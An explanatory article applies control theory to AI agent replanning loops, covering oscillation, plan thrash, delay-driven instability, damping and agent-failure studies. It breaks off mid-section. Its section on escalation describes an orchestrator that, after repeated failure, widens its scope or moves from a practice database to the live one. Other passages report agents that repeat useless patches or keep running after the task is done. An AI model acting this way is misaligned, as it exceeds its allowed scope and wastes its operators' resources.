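# Stability, escalation and runaway resource use in automated AI replanning loops

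## What is an automated replanning loop, and how can it go wrong?

An automated replanning loop is an AI system that acts, checks the result against a target, and makes a new plan whenever the result misses the target, without a person deciding each round. Most of these systems run on large language models, which take in and produce text. Developers call a model an agent when it is combined with software that lets it run commands, edit files or start other programs. JetBrains' *What Is an AI Agent Loop?*, a guide from a company that sells programming tools, describes a cycle in which the agent picks an action, carries it out, looks at the result, and then continues or stops. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which ends the exchange, an answer in a loop feeds the next decision, and nobody knows at the start how many rounds the job will take or what it will cost.

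Suppose a company's software has 400 automated tests, small programs that each check one piece of the software and report a pass or a fail. After an upgrade, 12 of them fail. The company gives the repair to an orchestrator, the program or model that assigns work, reads the results and decides what runs next. It reads the failures, writes a plan and sends out coding agents, one for every three failing tests, up to eight at once. After the agents edit the code, the test suite runs for 20 minutes and acts as the verifier, the part that checks whether the result meets the target. If every test passes, the loop ends. Otherwise the orchestrator plans again.

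People already run much larger jobs than this. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with no active human intervention. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. The project had no central orchestrator, so it is only loosely comparable to the test-suite example, but its success shows that a large bill alone does not mean a loop has run away.

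### Why every round costs money

Model providers charge for every token a model reads or writes. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. In long jobs, models read far more tokens than they write, because a model keeps no memory between calls and the surrounding software must resend any information the model needs about earlier rounds. In the compiler project, the agents read about 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million.

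If every round adds 5,000 tokens of plans, edits and test output, and each call resends the whole history, the model has to process 5,000 × n(n+1)/2 input tokens over n rounds. That is about 1 million tokens for twenty rounds and about 4 million for forty, so doubling the rounds nearly quadruples the total. Real bills often grow more slowly, since software can summarise old rounds and providers often discount repeated text. The history is also limited by the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at one call. Once the history fills it, the software has to drop or compress something.

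### The loop in control terms

Engineers were studying self-correcting systems, in a field called control theory, long before language models existed. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, divides the basic feedback loop into sensing, computation and actuation. Both a heated house and the test-suite loop have all three.

| Control term | Heated house | Test-suite loop |
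|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 °C | All 400 tests pass |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Test suite |
| Error (gap between target and measured result) | 3 °C too cold | 12 failing tests |
| Controller | Thermostat | Orchestrator |
| Actuator (the part that changes things) | Heater | Coding agents |
| Gain (strength of response to a given error) | Heat added per degree | One agent per three failing tests |
| Delay (time from an action to the correction based on its result) | Minutes until warm air reaches the thermometer | At least one 20-minute test run |
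| Saturation (asking for more than the system can deliver) | Heater already at full power | All eight agents busy |

The thermostat is the usual example of negative feedback, in which the correction pushes against the error. It switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. Negative feedback makes errors smaller, while positive feedback makes them bigger (Denker, 2015, *Feedback in Linear Control Systems including PID Controllers*). The howl of a microphone near its own loudspeaker is positive feedback. The microphone picks up a faint sound, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. The sound dies away if each trip round the circuit multiplies it by 0.9, but if each trip multiplies it by 1.1, fifty trips make it more than a hundred times louder. The howl stops growing only when the amplifier saturates, meaning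 that it reaches its maximum output.

The test-suite loop is meant to reduce the number of failing tests, just as the thermostat reduces the gap between the actual and set temperatures. If each round of repairs breaks more tests than it fixes, the number of failures grows with each round, like the sound in the microphone example.

A loop that corrects in the right direction can still be unstable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states, "Negative feedback is not synonymous with stability." For example, a heater that reacts strongly to an old temperature reading will overshoot. The exact mathematical condition under which the strength of the reaction and the delay together cause growing swings is given later.

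The delay in an agent loop is often much longer than a test run. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents step by step to find where each went wrong. The models were mostly from 2025. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive mistake by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one case, a command to change folders failed at step 2 without printing an error. The agent assumed the command had worked, built an entire website in the wrong place, and saw its first error message 21 steps later, at step 23.

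The control vocabulary fits loosely in other places too. A heater can close a three-degree gap bit by bit, but twelve failing tests may have twelve causes or one, so the count is a poor measure of the work remaining. Feedback can also carry sensor noise into the behaviour of the whole system (FBSwiki). In software, a flaky test, which passes or fails at random, can lead an agent to repair sound code. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe the intersection of control and language models as fragmented, with no unified framework. Control terms are useful for asking questions about an agent loop, but a theorem about heaters may not apply to one, so each case needs checking.

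### Four failures that look alike on the bill

People use "runaway loop" to mean at least four different things. Invented figures for the first five rounds of the test-suite loop show how they differ.

| Failure | Failing tests | Agents requested |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | 12, 4, 12, 4, 12 | 4, 2, 4, 2, 4 |
| Growth without limit | 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 | 4, 6, 9, 14, 20 |
| Steady repetition | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
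| Escalation | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |

The loop oscillates when fixing the login tests breaks the payment tests and fixing the payment tests breaks the login tests. An orchestrator that tracks only the number of failing tests can miss this. If six login tests and six payment tests fail in alternate rounds, the count is six every round, so the loop looks stuck when it is oscillating.

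Under growth without limit, each round creates more work than it clears, so the work keeps growing until something else stops it. In the table, failures rise by about half each round, and by the third round the orchestrator requests more than the eight agents it can have. From then on the loop runs at that cap, like the howling amplifier at full output.

Steady repetition is much easier to find in practice. JetBrains describes an agent that runs the tests, sees three failures, applies a patch, sees the same three failures and applies the same patch again. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents, found this often enough to include a test for it, which freezes runs at the third and sixth repetition of a useless action and checks whether the agent repeats it again. Of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' study, 15% spent most of their remaining steps on the same unsuccessful approach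 after the point of no return. Another 24% kept repairing the wrong problem, typically for 21 more steps. Those agents varied their actions, but in terms of resource use they belong here too, because they kept taking steps without getting closer to a solution. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a classification of agent failures, adds a related case in which the agent finishes the task but keeps going, using resources when there is no error left to correct.

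Ordinary code can produce steady repetition even when the model behaves normally. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches source code for loops that can keep calling a model with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of the 6,549 projects they scanned. One was a planner that requested a plan from the model, then requested another whenever it could not read the reply or the plan failed a check, with no cap on attempts, time or tokens. In 19 of the 68 loops, the stored history or other working state also grew, so each pass could use more resources than the one before. They found the loops by analysing code, so they counted places where a runaway could happen and did not measure how often one did.

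Escalation is a rise in spending, effort, permissions or scope that follows repeated failure. In the table, the orchestrator doubles its request every time the tests fail, although the error has not changed. It could also widen the job from three files to the whole codebase, or move from a practice database to the live one. The response depends on how long the failure has lasted as well as how large it is, so escalation resembles windup, the build-up of stored error discussed in a later section. Escalation can also be good engineering when it has a fixed limit, as in a rule that tries a cheap model, then an expensive one, and finally a person.

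Only some of these failures are instability in the mathematical sense. FBSwiki defines a loop as stable when bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Growth without limit fails that test. Oscillation passes if the swings shrink and fails if they grow. Swings of constant size, as in the table, are a borderline case because they stay bounded but never settle. Steady repetition passes, since twelve failures remain twelve failures, but the total bill climbs for as long as the loop runs. Escalation is stable if measured by the number of failing tests, which is bounded, but unstable if measured by the number of agents requested, unless the rule caps that number. Proving the test-suite loop stable by looking only at test failures would therefore rule out just growth without limit and the worst form of oscillation, in which the swings grow.

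### Which part of the system closes the loop

The harness is the software between a model and its task. It selects the text the model sees, runs the commands the model requests, checks the output, and decides when to retry or stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that an agent is a closed loop and that the feedback path belongs to the harness. At each step, the harness shows the model part of the system's state, which is its full working history plus any stored memory. The model returns an action, and the harness carries it out, filters the result and writes the next state. The model on its own is therefore "open-loop", meaning that it gets no feedback on what its actions did. It can correct a mistake only if the harness shows it the evidence.

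They derive three properties of the harness from this. Context drift is the rate at which task-relevant information leaves the context window. The other two are stability and control lag, whose definitions need careful reading.

Zhang and colleagues call a run stable if its expected distance from the goal never rises from one step to the next. In symbols, E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ), where sₜ is the state at step t and V is its distance from the states that satisfy the goal. If V is the number of failing tests, a loop stuck at 12 meets the condition, so steady repetition counts as stable, even though they list "execution runaway" among the symptoms of instability. An agent that has to take a module apart before rebuilding it violates the condition on the way to success. They leave the choice of distance open, and a better choice might accommodate the rebuilding agent. No choice would rule out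 the stuck loop, because its distance from the goal doesn't increase while it stays in the same state.

Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly and the correction reaching the model. For the agent that built its website in the wrong folder, the lag was probably about one step, because the error message at step 23 went straight back to it. In the ordinary control sense, the delay began with the mistake at step 2 and lasted more than twenty steps. Control lag doesn't count the steps before detection, when most of the damage occurred.

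Zhang and colleagues did not measure any of the three quantities. They ran three models under three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks, twice each. Under the barest harness, the models solved between 52% and 55% of the tasks. The fullest harness added retries, self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to roll back, and the models solved between 60.5% and 65.5%. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under a fixed harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The difference between models was small partly because the researchers chose models that were already close on a public ranking, and they limit their claim to such cases. Each harness also changed many things at once, including how much history the model saw, so the gain can't be attributed to better feedback alone. Even with the extra checking, the fullest harness used fewer tokens than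 the barest across the three models (about 82 million compared with 109 million), though it cost slightly more ($78 compared with $71).

They also claim that replacing a model with a better one does not improve a system's response to an anomaly, which is hard to accept given Zhao and colleagues' runs. Error messages appeared in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones. But the agent responded to at least one such signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with only 37% of the failed ones. In most of the failed runs, the agent received feedback and did nothing with it, though harder tasks may account for part of the gap. Even Zhang and colleagues' simplest harness, which they call an open-loop baseline, passed raw error messages back to the model.

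*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, treats the division of control between the model and the surrounding software as one of a builder's main design choices. The orchestrator in the test-suite example may itself be a language model. In that case, the harness still controls whether the test results get back to the orchestrator, but the loop's gain, or how strongly it reacts to twelve failures, depends on the model as well.

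## When does correcting harder or later make a loop oscillate?

The simplest loop that can oscillate removes a fixed share of an error in every round, but may work from an old reading of that error:

next error = current error − a × (error L rounds ago)

The number a is the gain, and L is the delay in rounds, so at L = 0 the loop uses the current error. Errors can be positive or negative. For the heated house, a positive error can mean that the room is too cold and a negative one that it is too warm.

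Suppose the room is 1 °C too cold and a is 0.5. With no delay, each correction halves the remaining error, to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Now suppose the readings are five rounds old and the room has been 1 °C too cold for all of that time. The error runs 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5, −2, −2.25. The room reaches the right temperature after two rounds, but the old readings still show it as too cold, so the controller adds another half degree in each of the next four. By the time the readings show a warm room, it is 2.25 °C too warm. The controller then overcools it for the same reason, and in round 17 the room is 4.6 °C too cold. Each swing is about twice the size of the one before.

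### The highest safe gain

We can find where the swings stop dying out by assuming the error has the form zᵗ, where t counts the rounds and z is a possibly complex number that multiplies the error each round. Substituting this into the equation gives zᴸ(z − 1) = −a. The loop settles if every solution z has a size below 1, which is true for very small positive gains. As the gain rises, some z eventually reaches a size of exactly 1, so it turns the error through an angle θ each round without shrinking it.

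At that point the two sides of the equation must match in size and direction. The size of z − 1 is 2 sin(θ/2), so a = 2 sin(θ/2). The left side points at an angle of Lθ + θ/2 + π/2 and the right side at π, which makes the smallest possible θ equal to π/(2L + 1). The loop is therefore stable only when

0 < a < 2 sin(π/(4L + 2)).

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, proves this limit and also proves that no higher gain makes the loop stable again.

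| Delay L (rounds) | Ceiling on a | Length of one full swing at the ceiling | Highest a with no overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 rounds | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 rounds | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a similar calculation for an error that starts out steady. A loop with a gain between the value in that column and the ceiling overshoots but settles. Even a stable loop can perform badly. At L = 5 and a = 0.25, a room that starts 1 °C too cold becomes almost 0.9 °C too warm before it slowly settles.

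For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the gain that a loop can tolerate. A gain of 0.5 is stable with a delay of two rounds but not with three, where the limit is 0.445. The gain, a, must also be above zero. If it is negative, every correction pushes the wrong way, and the error grows without oscillating, whatever the delay.

Engineers explain the ceiling with two quantities, phase lag and loop gain. Phase lag is how far a correction trails behind the swing that caused it, as a share of one full swing. A correction that trails by half a swing arrives after the error has changed sign, so it makes the error larger. Old readings cause only part of this lag. Corrections also accumulate, and their total peaks some time after the largest single correction. In the 22-round swing, half a swing is 11 rounds. Accumulation accounts for 5.5 of those rounds, the delay in readings for five,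 and correcting in steps for the remaining half round.

Loop gain is the factor by which a swing grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop, like the 0.9 and 1.1 in the microphone example. For the 22-round swing, loop gain is a/0.285, so when a = 0.5 the swing comes back 1.76 times as large. The loop is stable if the swing that comes back half a cycle late is smaller than when it started.

### What counts as a delay

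L is the delay measured in rounds, so time spent waiting adds to L only if the loop acts during it. An orchestrator that waits for its 20-minute test run before every new plan has L = 0, because the code doesn't change while the tests run. If it replans every four minutes and starts a new test run each time, the newest finished result is for the code as it was five plans ago, so L = 5. Waiting is slower but raises the ceiling from 0.285 to 2.

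A controller that can't wait to see the results of earlier corrections can keep track of the ones it has already sent. If it adjusts the old reading for their expected effect, it is effectively working from a current reading, and the delay drops out of the stability condition. That effect is easy to calculate for a heater, but a coding agent sent to repair three tests may repair all of them or none, so the orchestrator can't reliably predict how much to adjust.

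People often correct again before their last correction has taken effect, and business schools teach this mistake with the Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order from the next in line. Shipments typically take two weeks, and many players forget the beer already on its way and order again, so a small change in customer demand becomes a huge swing at the factory. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. Many earlier models had costs about ten times those of student teams. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and the best setup, which also had shared data, tuned prompts and spending limits, had costs up to 80% lower than the students'.

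The delays are built into the game, so the gap between the two GPT models must come from how each model responded to those delays. Long and colleagues also found that orders differed between repeated runs, even with identical customer demand, and that the differences grew larger further up the supply chain and from week to week. They call this the agent bullwhip. It measures differences between runs, so it can't be used to tell whether any single run was above the ceiling.

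### Testing the limit on language models

Itkin, an independent researcher, posted his preprint in June 2026 and heavily revised it in September. He studied whether fact-checking could destabilise a group of language models that discuss a claim. In his mathematical model, each agent's belief is a number, which moves towards its neighbours' numbers in every round. Some agents always hold the true value. A separate verification step pushes the others towards that value, based on what they believed L rounds ago, and faulty agents add a constant pull towards a wrong answer.

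If influence between agents is mutual, the network's error splits into independent patterns. Each pattern follows the equation above, but with a constant pull from the faulty agents added and only a share c of the current error surviving each round of discussion. With a delay of two rounds, the ceiling on verification strength is 0.618 when c is 1 and 0.781 when c is 0.5. The pattern that fades most slowly sets the limit for the whole group, so connecting agents more closely to truthful neighbours allows stronger verification. Even a stable group generally settles some distance from the truth because the faulty agents' pull is constant.

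Itkin first simulated eight agents without any language model, using a verifier whose correction levels off for large errors. The predicted maximum correction strengths without oscillation were 16.30, 10.21 and 7.45, in the mathematical model's own units, for delays of one, two and three rounds. In the simulation, oscillation began at 16.57, 10.38 and 7.57. The gap is 1.7% each time, which reflects the spacing of the strengths he tried. The agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't provide evidence about language models.

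He used six open models and eight questions with numerical answers. In every round, outside code took an agent's current estimate, subtracted half the error in its estimate from some rounds earlier (the delay), and gave the agent the result as a suggestion. He prompted the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers, and to use no outside knowledge. He ran each model 24 times at each delay. A run counted as an overshoot if the average estimate was clearly above the truth at one point and clearly below it at another.

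| Model | Overshoot at L = 5 (ceiling 0.285) | Overshoot at L = 0 (ceiling 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 96% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 96% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% | 0% |

The contrast is large, but the outside code supplied both the gain and the delay. The models only followed the correction rule, and Mistral-Nemo apparently followed it less closely. The experiment shows that an unstable correction rule can act through language models that follow it, but not that a model checking facts in its own way would follow such a rule. An overshoot is also weaker evidence of instability than a growing swing, since a stable loop can overshoot before it settles.

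Itkin then ran a study closer to ordinary fact-checking, with 400 questions from two public collections. Three agents discussed each question with four peers that always gave wrong answers, while a verifier responded either at once or five rounds late. He wanted to find out whether the delay made the share of wrong agents fluctuate more in the second half of each run. But agents often declined to answer, and refusals couldn't be scored as right or wrong, so he calculated the range of results that the missing scores would allow. On a measure that can't exceed 0.5, the average effect of the delay could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.21 on one collection and from −0.14 to +0.13 on the other, so the delay may have increased the fluctuation, reduced it or had no effect.

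The only clear difference was that agents on one collection declined slightly less often when verification was late (11.6% of answers compared with 12.8%). Itkin chose that comparison after seeing earlier results, and fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more correct answers.

In the September version he also withdraws several claims from June. Because of an indexing error, runs labelled with delays of 1 and 6 had delays of 0 and 5. A gain of 1.5 with no delay also settles, as the ceiling of 2 implies, so he drops the claim that only a low gain with a short delay is stable. He no longer infers that deployed agents are more stable than the theory predicts, or that equal delays in discussion and verification are always the worst case. The biggest change is on factual questions. He wrote in June that evidence-based checking eliminates the oscillation, but he now considers the experiments behind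 that claim inconclusive.

### Borrowing from networked control

Control engineers have long dealt with sensors and controllers that communicate over unreliable networks. In their September 2026 survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan match the weaknesses of language models to problems these engineers already know how to analyse. The match is less close for a replanning loop than for the robots and power grids Du and Chan consider.

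| Feature of the language model | Control counterpart in Du and Chan's survey | Fit with a replanning loop |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | Delay | Good if the system keeps changing while the model works; otherwise L stays at 0 |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost message; the last setting stays in force | Poor if the harness retries, since that adds work |
| Plausible but wrong output | Disturbance of limited size | Doubtful, since nobody knows the limit |
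| Output made of tokens | Rounding to fixed steps | Good for a number, poor for a plan |

Du and Chan recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor that adjusts the goals or limits of a conventional controller every few seconds or minutes. The controller reacts within milliseconds and has its own stability proof. If it can absorb disturbances and the model's errors have a known bound, the whole system stays within some distance of its target, which grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls to the model. They present this as a design template, not a theorem, because nobody can yet supply the bound. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so its confidence doesn't reveal the size of its error. They found almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop.

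The test-suite loop has a more basic problem, because it has no conventional controller beneath the orchestrator. If the orchestrator misreads a result and sends agents to "repair" sound code, nothing faster and more reliable corrects the mistake. Treating the mistake as a disturbance may also understate it, because a disturbance shifts the error once, whereas a repeated misreading can make the gain negative.

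### What it would take to measure the gain

To compare a real loop with the ceiling, we need a number for a. Occasionally somebody has recorded one, as Itkin did in his code. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests for language-model agents, includes a Beer Game in which the other players order by formula, and one parameter sets how fast they close the gap between actual and target stock. Orders take one week to travel and deliveries take two. The equation applies if demand is steady, the supplier never runs out, and the formula ignores both backlogs and beer on its way. The ceiling on that parameter would then be 0.618 if L is 2 or 0.445 if L is 3, depending on when in the week the player counts the stock.

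In the test-suite loop, the gain *a* is the number of agents sent per failing test multiplied by the average number of tests each agent repairs, minus those it breaks. The orchestrator's rule sets only the first factor, at one agent per three failing tests. If each agent repairs a net average of three tests, *a* is 1 and one round clears every failure. If the average is 1.5, *a* is 0.5, and if agents break more tests than they repair, *a* is negative.

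Estimating the missing half from the loop's logs can give badly wrong results. The orchestrator sends more agents when the code is in worse shape, so the logs may link large teams with poor results even if every agent helps. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes this as a standard difficulty in estimating how a system behaves while a controller is acting on it, because the controller's actions already contain the noise that the estimate is supposed to separate out. The paper adds that a loop that works well hardly changes, so it produces little to learn from, and that the feedback itself may change over time.

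Engineers solve this problem by deliberately disturbing the loop. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) includes an external signal for this purpose and requires the loop to be stable during data collection, since the measurements could otherwise grow without limit. For the test-suite loop, an experimenter could break three, six or nine working tests at random times, then count the agents sent and the failures cleared in each later round. The timing and size of the response would give L and a, respectively.

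One trial of each kind wouldn't be enough. Among the earlier models in the Beer Game, total costs across identical runs varied by 13% to 46% of the average, so a is better treated as a spread of values than as one number. Any estimate of a would also hold only over a limited range, because above 24 failing tests all eight agents are busy and the response stops growing. The model may also react differently once its history is full of failed attempts.

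Itkin tried to estimate the coefficients of his equation from the logs of an earlier factual study. At zero delay the current error and the delayed error are the same number, so their effects can't be separated, and many of the longer-delay runs were too short or too flat to help. He has withdrawn his original interpretation of that analysis. Nosrati and colleagues describe another line of research, on the stability of a language model's internal representations. That research wouldn't determine the coefficient *a* either, because *a* also depends on the tools, the code and the harness.

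### Does a pass/fail target have a signed error?

The overshoot in the worked example requires an error that can change sign, as when a room goes from too cold to too warm. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of correction methods, notes that feedback to a model can be a bare verdict of good or bad, a number, or a comment in ordinary language. A bare verdict gives neither the size nor the direction of the error, so it carries less information than even a crude thermostat's signal, which indicates whether to heat or stop. A count of failing tests has a size but can't fall below zero, so it can't overshoot in this way.

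In June, Itkin thought this ruled out oscillation caused by delay, but his September version contains a counterexample. In terms of the test-suite loop, one new test fails in every round, and the agents repair as many tests as were failing one round earlier, up to two. Starting from a clean suite, the number of failures runs 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and then repeats forever. Without the new failures, the count would fall to zero and stay there.

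The count never goes negative, but it swings around 1, the level at which repairs would exactly balance new failures, so the error measured from that level can be positive or negative. The cycle lasts six rounds, which matches the prediction in the table of ceilings for a delay of one round and a gain of 1. A pass/fail loop can therefore oscillate in the control sense if something keeps producing new failures, such as agents that break one test while repairing another, or other people who are still editing the codebase.

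Some settings behind a test can also be wrong in either direction. A time limit can be too short or too long, and a security check too strict or too lax. If the verifier reports only "fail", the agent has to guess which way to adjust the setting, and half of its corrections may go the wrong way. If the test reports "timed out after 30 seconds, expected 10", the agent can tell which direction to go.

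*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) defines oscillation without using a sign, so the definition applies to answers with no natural scale. A model oscillates if its answer matches the one from two rounds earlier but differs from the one in between. On the paper's own set of 440 reasoning tasks, GPT-4 oscillated in 14.5% of cases when simply asked to reconsider, and in 3.6% when the paper's system diagnosed the type of error, gave specific instructions and could return to an earlier version. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the runs allowed at most three corrections, which was too few for longer cycles to appear.

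Their measure of overshoot fits the control-theory meaning less well. It counts any correction after which the estimated error rises noticeably, including one that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Such a correction does damage, but it doesn't push the answer past the target. The error estimate also comes from the model's own agreement, confidence and logic checks, so it can miss errors the model doesn't detect.

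In these runs the model always corrected its latest answer, so L was 0. With zero delay, the equation allows a lasting back-and-forth only if the gain is at least 2, meaning that each correction overshoots by at least as much as the original error. That is a strange description of a model choosing between two answers, because the model can alternate just because each answer looks wrong once chosen. Reducing the delay would not stop this.

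## Why do replanning systems switch back and forth between plans?

Plan thrash is switching between plans so often that the system finishes none of them. Network and cloud engineers call similar behaviour flapping. An orchestrator that alternates between two plans can waste all the work done on both, which is more than the little output lost each time a model alternates between two answers.

Suppose the orchestrator in the test-suite example has two ways to repair its 12 failing tests. Plan A updates the old code piece by piece, and plan B replaces the outdated component. Each plan takes five rounds, and switching throws away unfinished work. If the ranking of the two plans flips every three rounds, the orchestrator spends three rounds on A, three on B, and then starts A again from the beginning. After 30 rounds, it has switched nine times and finished neither plan.

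Delayed test results can cause this switching. Suppose plans A and B both break some tests before they repair any, and test results arrive two rounds late. After three rounds of A, the newest results show the damage from A's first round, so the orchestrator moves to B. Three rounds later, the newest results show the damage from B's first round, so it moves back to A. Lowering the gain wouldn't help here, because the orchestrator is choosing between plans, not deciding how strongly to correct.

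Noise can also cause thrash. If two plans are equally good and a model scores both before every round, each is equally likely to win. One of them has to win five times in a row to finish, which takes 31 rounds on average. Even if one plan is better and scores higher 80% of the time, finishing takes about ten rounds on average, twice the minimum of five.

The orchestrator makes both problems worse if it ignores the work that switching would throw away. After three rounds of A, it should compare two more rounds of A with five rounds of B, not compare the plans as if neither had started. Counting the three finished rounds isn't the sunk-cost fallacy, because they reduce the work that remains. If the harness saves unfinished work instead of discarding it, A can resume in round 7 and finish in round 8, even though the ranking keeps flipping.

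Another remedy is to switch only after the rival plan has won three rounds in a row. With coin-flip scores, this cuts the average time to finish from 31 rounds to about 5.8. It is a form of hysteresis, a rule that requires a larger change to switch than to stay. The orchestrator could also stay with each plan for a minimum number of rounds, called a dwell time, before it may switch. With a dwell time of five rounds, it finishes in five. But if the rival has become better, the orchestrator switches two rounds late under the three-win rule and up to four rounds late under the dwell time.

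### How firmly should an agent commit?

Kinny and Georgeff studied this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear while it plans and moves. A bold agent finishes its plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that rarely needed to change. Cautious agents tended to do better when the grid changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone.

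An agent can also repair its plan, keeping most of it and changing only the part that failed. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared plan repair with planning from scratch. Its repair method preserved more of the old plan and could also produce a working plan more efficiently. In the test-suite loop, repair might keep the finished login changes and replan only the payment work, so a change of plan would waste less. In the worst case, though, repairing a plan is no more efficient than making a new one.

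Fox and colleagues use "stability" to mean similarity to the old plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) notes that they chose the word by analogy with control theory, but a system can be stable in one sense and not the other. For example, an agent that changes one line of a hopeless plan in every round has very stable plans in their sense but never gets closer to the target.

### How damping slowed down the internet

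Routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. A faulty link can make a route disappear and return repeatedly, and each change sends more updates to other routers. With route-flap damping, a router ignores a route that changes too often. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) describes this method, which is meant to prevent sustained oscillation without slowing the recovery of routes that are usually stable.

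Route flap damping adds penalty points to a route each time it changes, and the points decay over time. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) lists the default settings of two manufacturers. On Cisco routers, each withdrawal of a route adds 1,000 points, and the total halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when the total exceeds 2,000 and accepts it again when the total falls to 750. Three withdrawals in quick succession suppress a route for about 30 minutes, the time it takes 3,000 points to halve twice. The gap between 2,000 and 750 is a form of hysteresis. With a single threshold, the router would drop or restore the route every time the total crossed it.

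*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, a 2002 paper by Mao, Govindan and colleagues, showed that damping could greatly delay the recovery of fairly stable routes. RIPE, a forum of network operators, emphasises path hunting as a cause. After a route fails, routers try one alternative after another, and each attempt can trigger more updates. Damping counts those updates as flaps, so one real failure can look like many. Sites with more connections had more alternatives to try and received heavier penalties. Pelsser and colleagues report that many operators turned damping off.

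The obvious correction was to raise the penalty threshold. RIPE published measurements of what that would gain and lose, compared with no damping.

| Penalty threshold | Address blocks suppressed at some point | Reduction in routing updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11% |

Raising the suppression threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 cuts the share of suppressed address blocks by 85% and keeps about two-fifths of the reduction in updates. A small number of routes caused much of the instability, so a rule aimed at extreme cases could still reduce updates. Instability in agent loops may not be as concentrated, but a rule that counts changes can cause the same problem there. After one real failure, a sensible orchestrator may try several plans in quick succession, and a rule that freezes it after three changes of plan would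 interrupt that search.

### Damping in a cloud autoscaler

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines. Its autoscaler adds or removes copies of a program to keep a measurement, such as processor use, close to a target. According to the documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it checks every 15 seconds by default and calculates:

copies needed = current copies × (measured value ÷ target value), rounded up

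*KEP-4951*, a Kubernetes design proposal, describes an example with 100 copies and a measurement 7% above target. The formula gives 107 copies, but the autoscaler stays at 100 because it ignores differences smaller than its default tolerance of 10%.

It also has a stabilization window. Before removing copies, the autoscaler uses the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes. The default window for adding copies is zero, so it responds quickly when demand rises. If the calculated need alternates between 10 and 14 copies, the autoscaler goes up to 14 and stays there. After a real fall from 14 to 10, it may run four unneeded copies for five minutes. The documentation confusingly compares flapping to hysteresis, a word engineers normally use for the remedy.

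The autoscaler also allows for corrections that haven't taken effect yet. Suppose four copies are running at twice their target load, so it requests eight. Fifteen seconds later, the four new copies are still starting and the original four are still overloaded. The autoscaler counts the new copies as carrying no load, which brings the average across all eight down to the target, so it requests no more. If it doubled the number of copies again, it would request 16. Many Beer Game players forget to make the same allowance for beer that is already on its way.

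Switching between plans is harder to damp than changes in the number of copies an autoscaler runs. An autoscaler can go from 10 copies to 11, but an orchestrator can't move a tenth of the way from updating a component to replacing it. A stabilization window also needs options that can be ranked, because it picks the highest recent one. An orchestrator could apply a window to the number of agents it sends, but plans A and B have no natural order.

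### When switching between good options is unstable

The orchestrator in the opening example makes no progress, but its error doesn't necessarily grow. In control theory, switching between controllers can make an error grow without limit, even if each controller would bring it to zero on its own. This can happen because a stable controller may let the error rise for a while before shrinking it. If the system keeps switching to another controller before the error starts to shrink, the error keeps growing.

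*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, March 2026) applies this theory to an AI agent that chooses among controllers, called modes. V measures the distance from the target. Within a mode, V shrinks at a rate of at least g, and each switch multiplies it by at most v. V can jump at a switch because each mode has its own version of V. For a replanning loop, we could also think of the jump as the work that a switch undoes.

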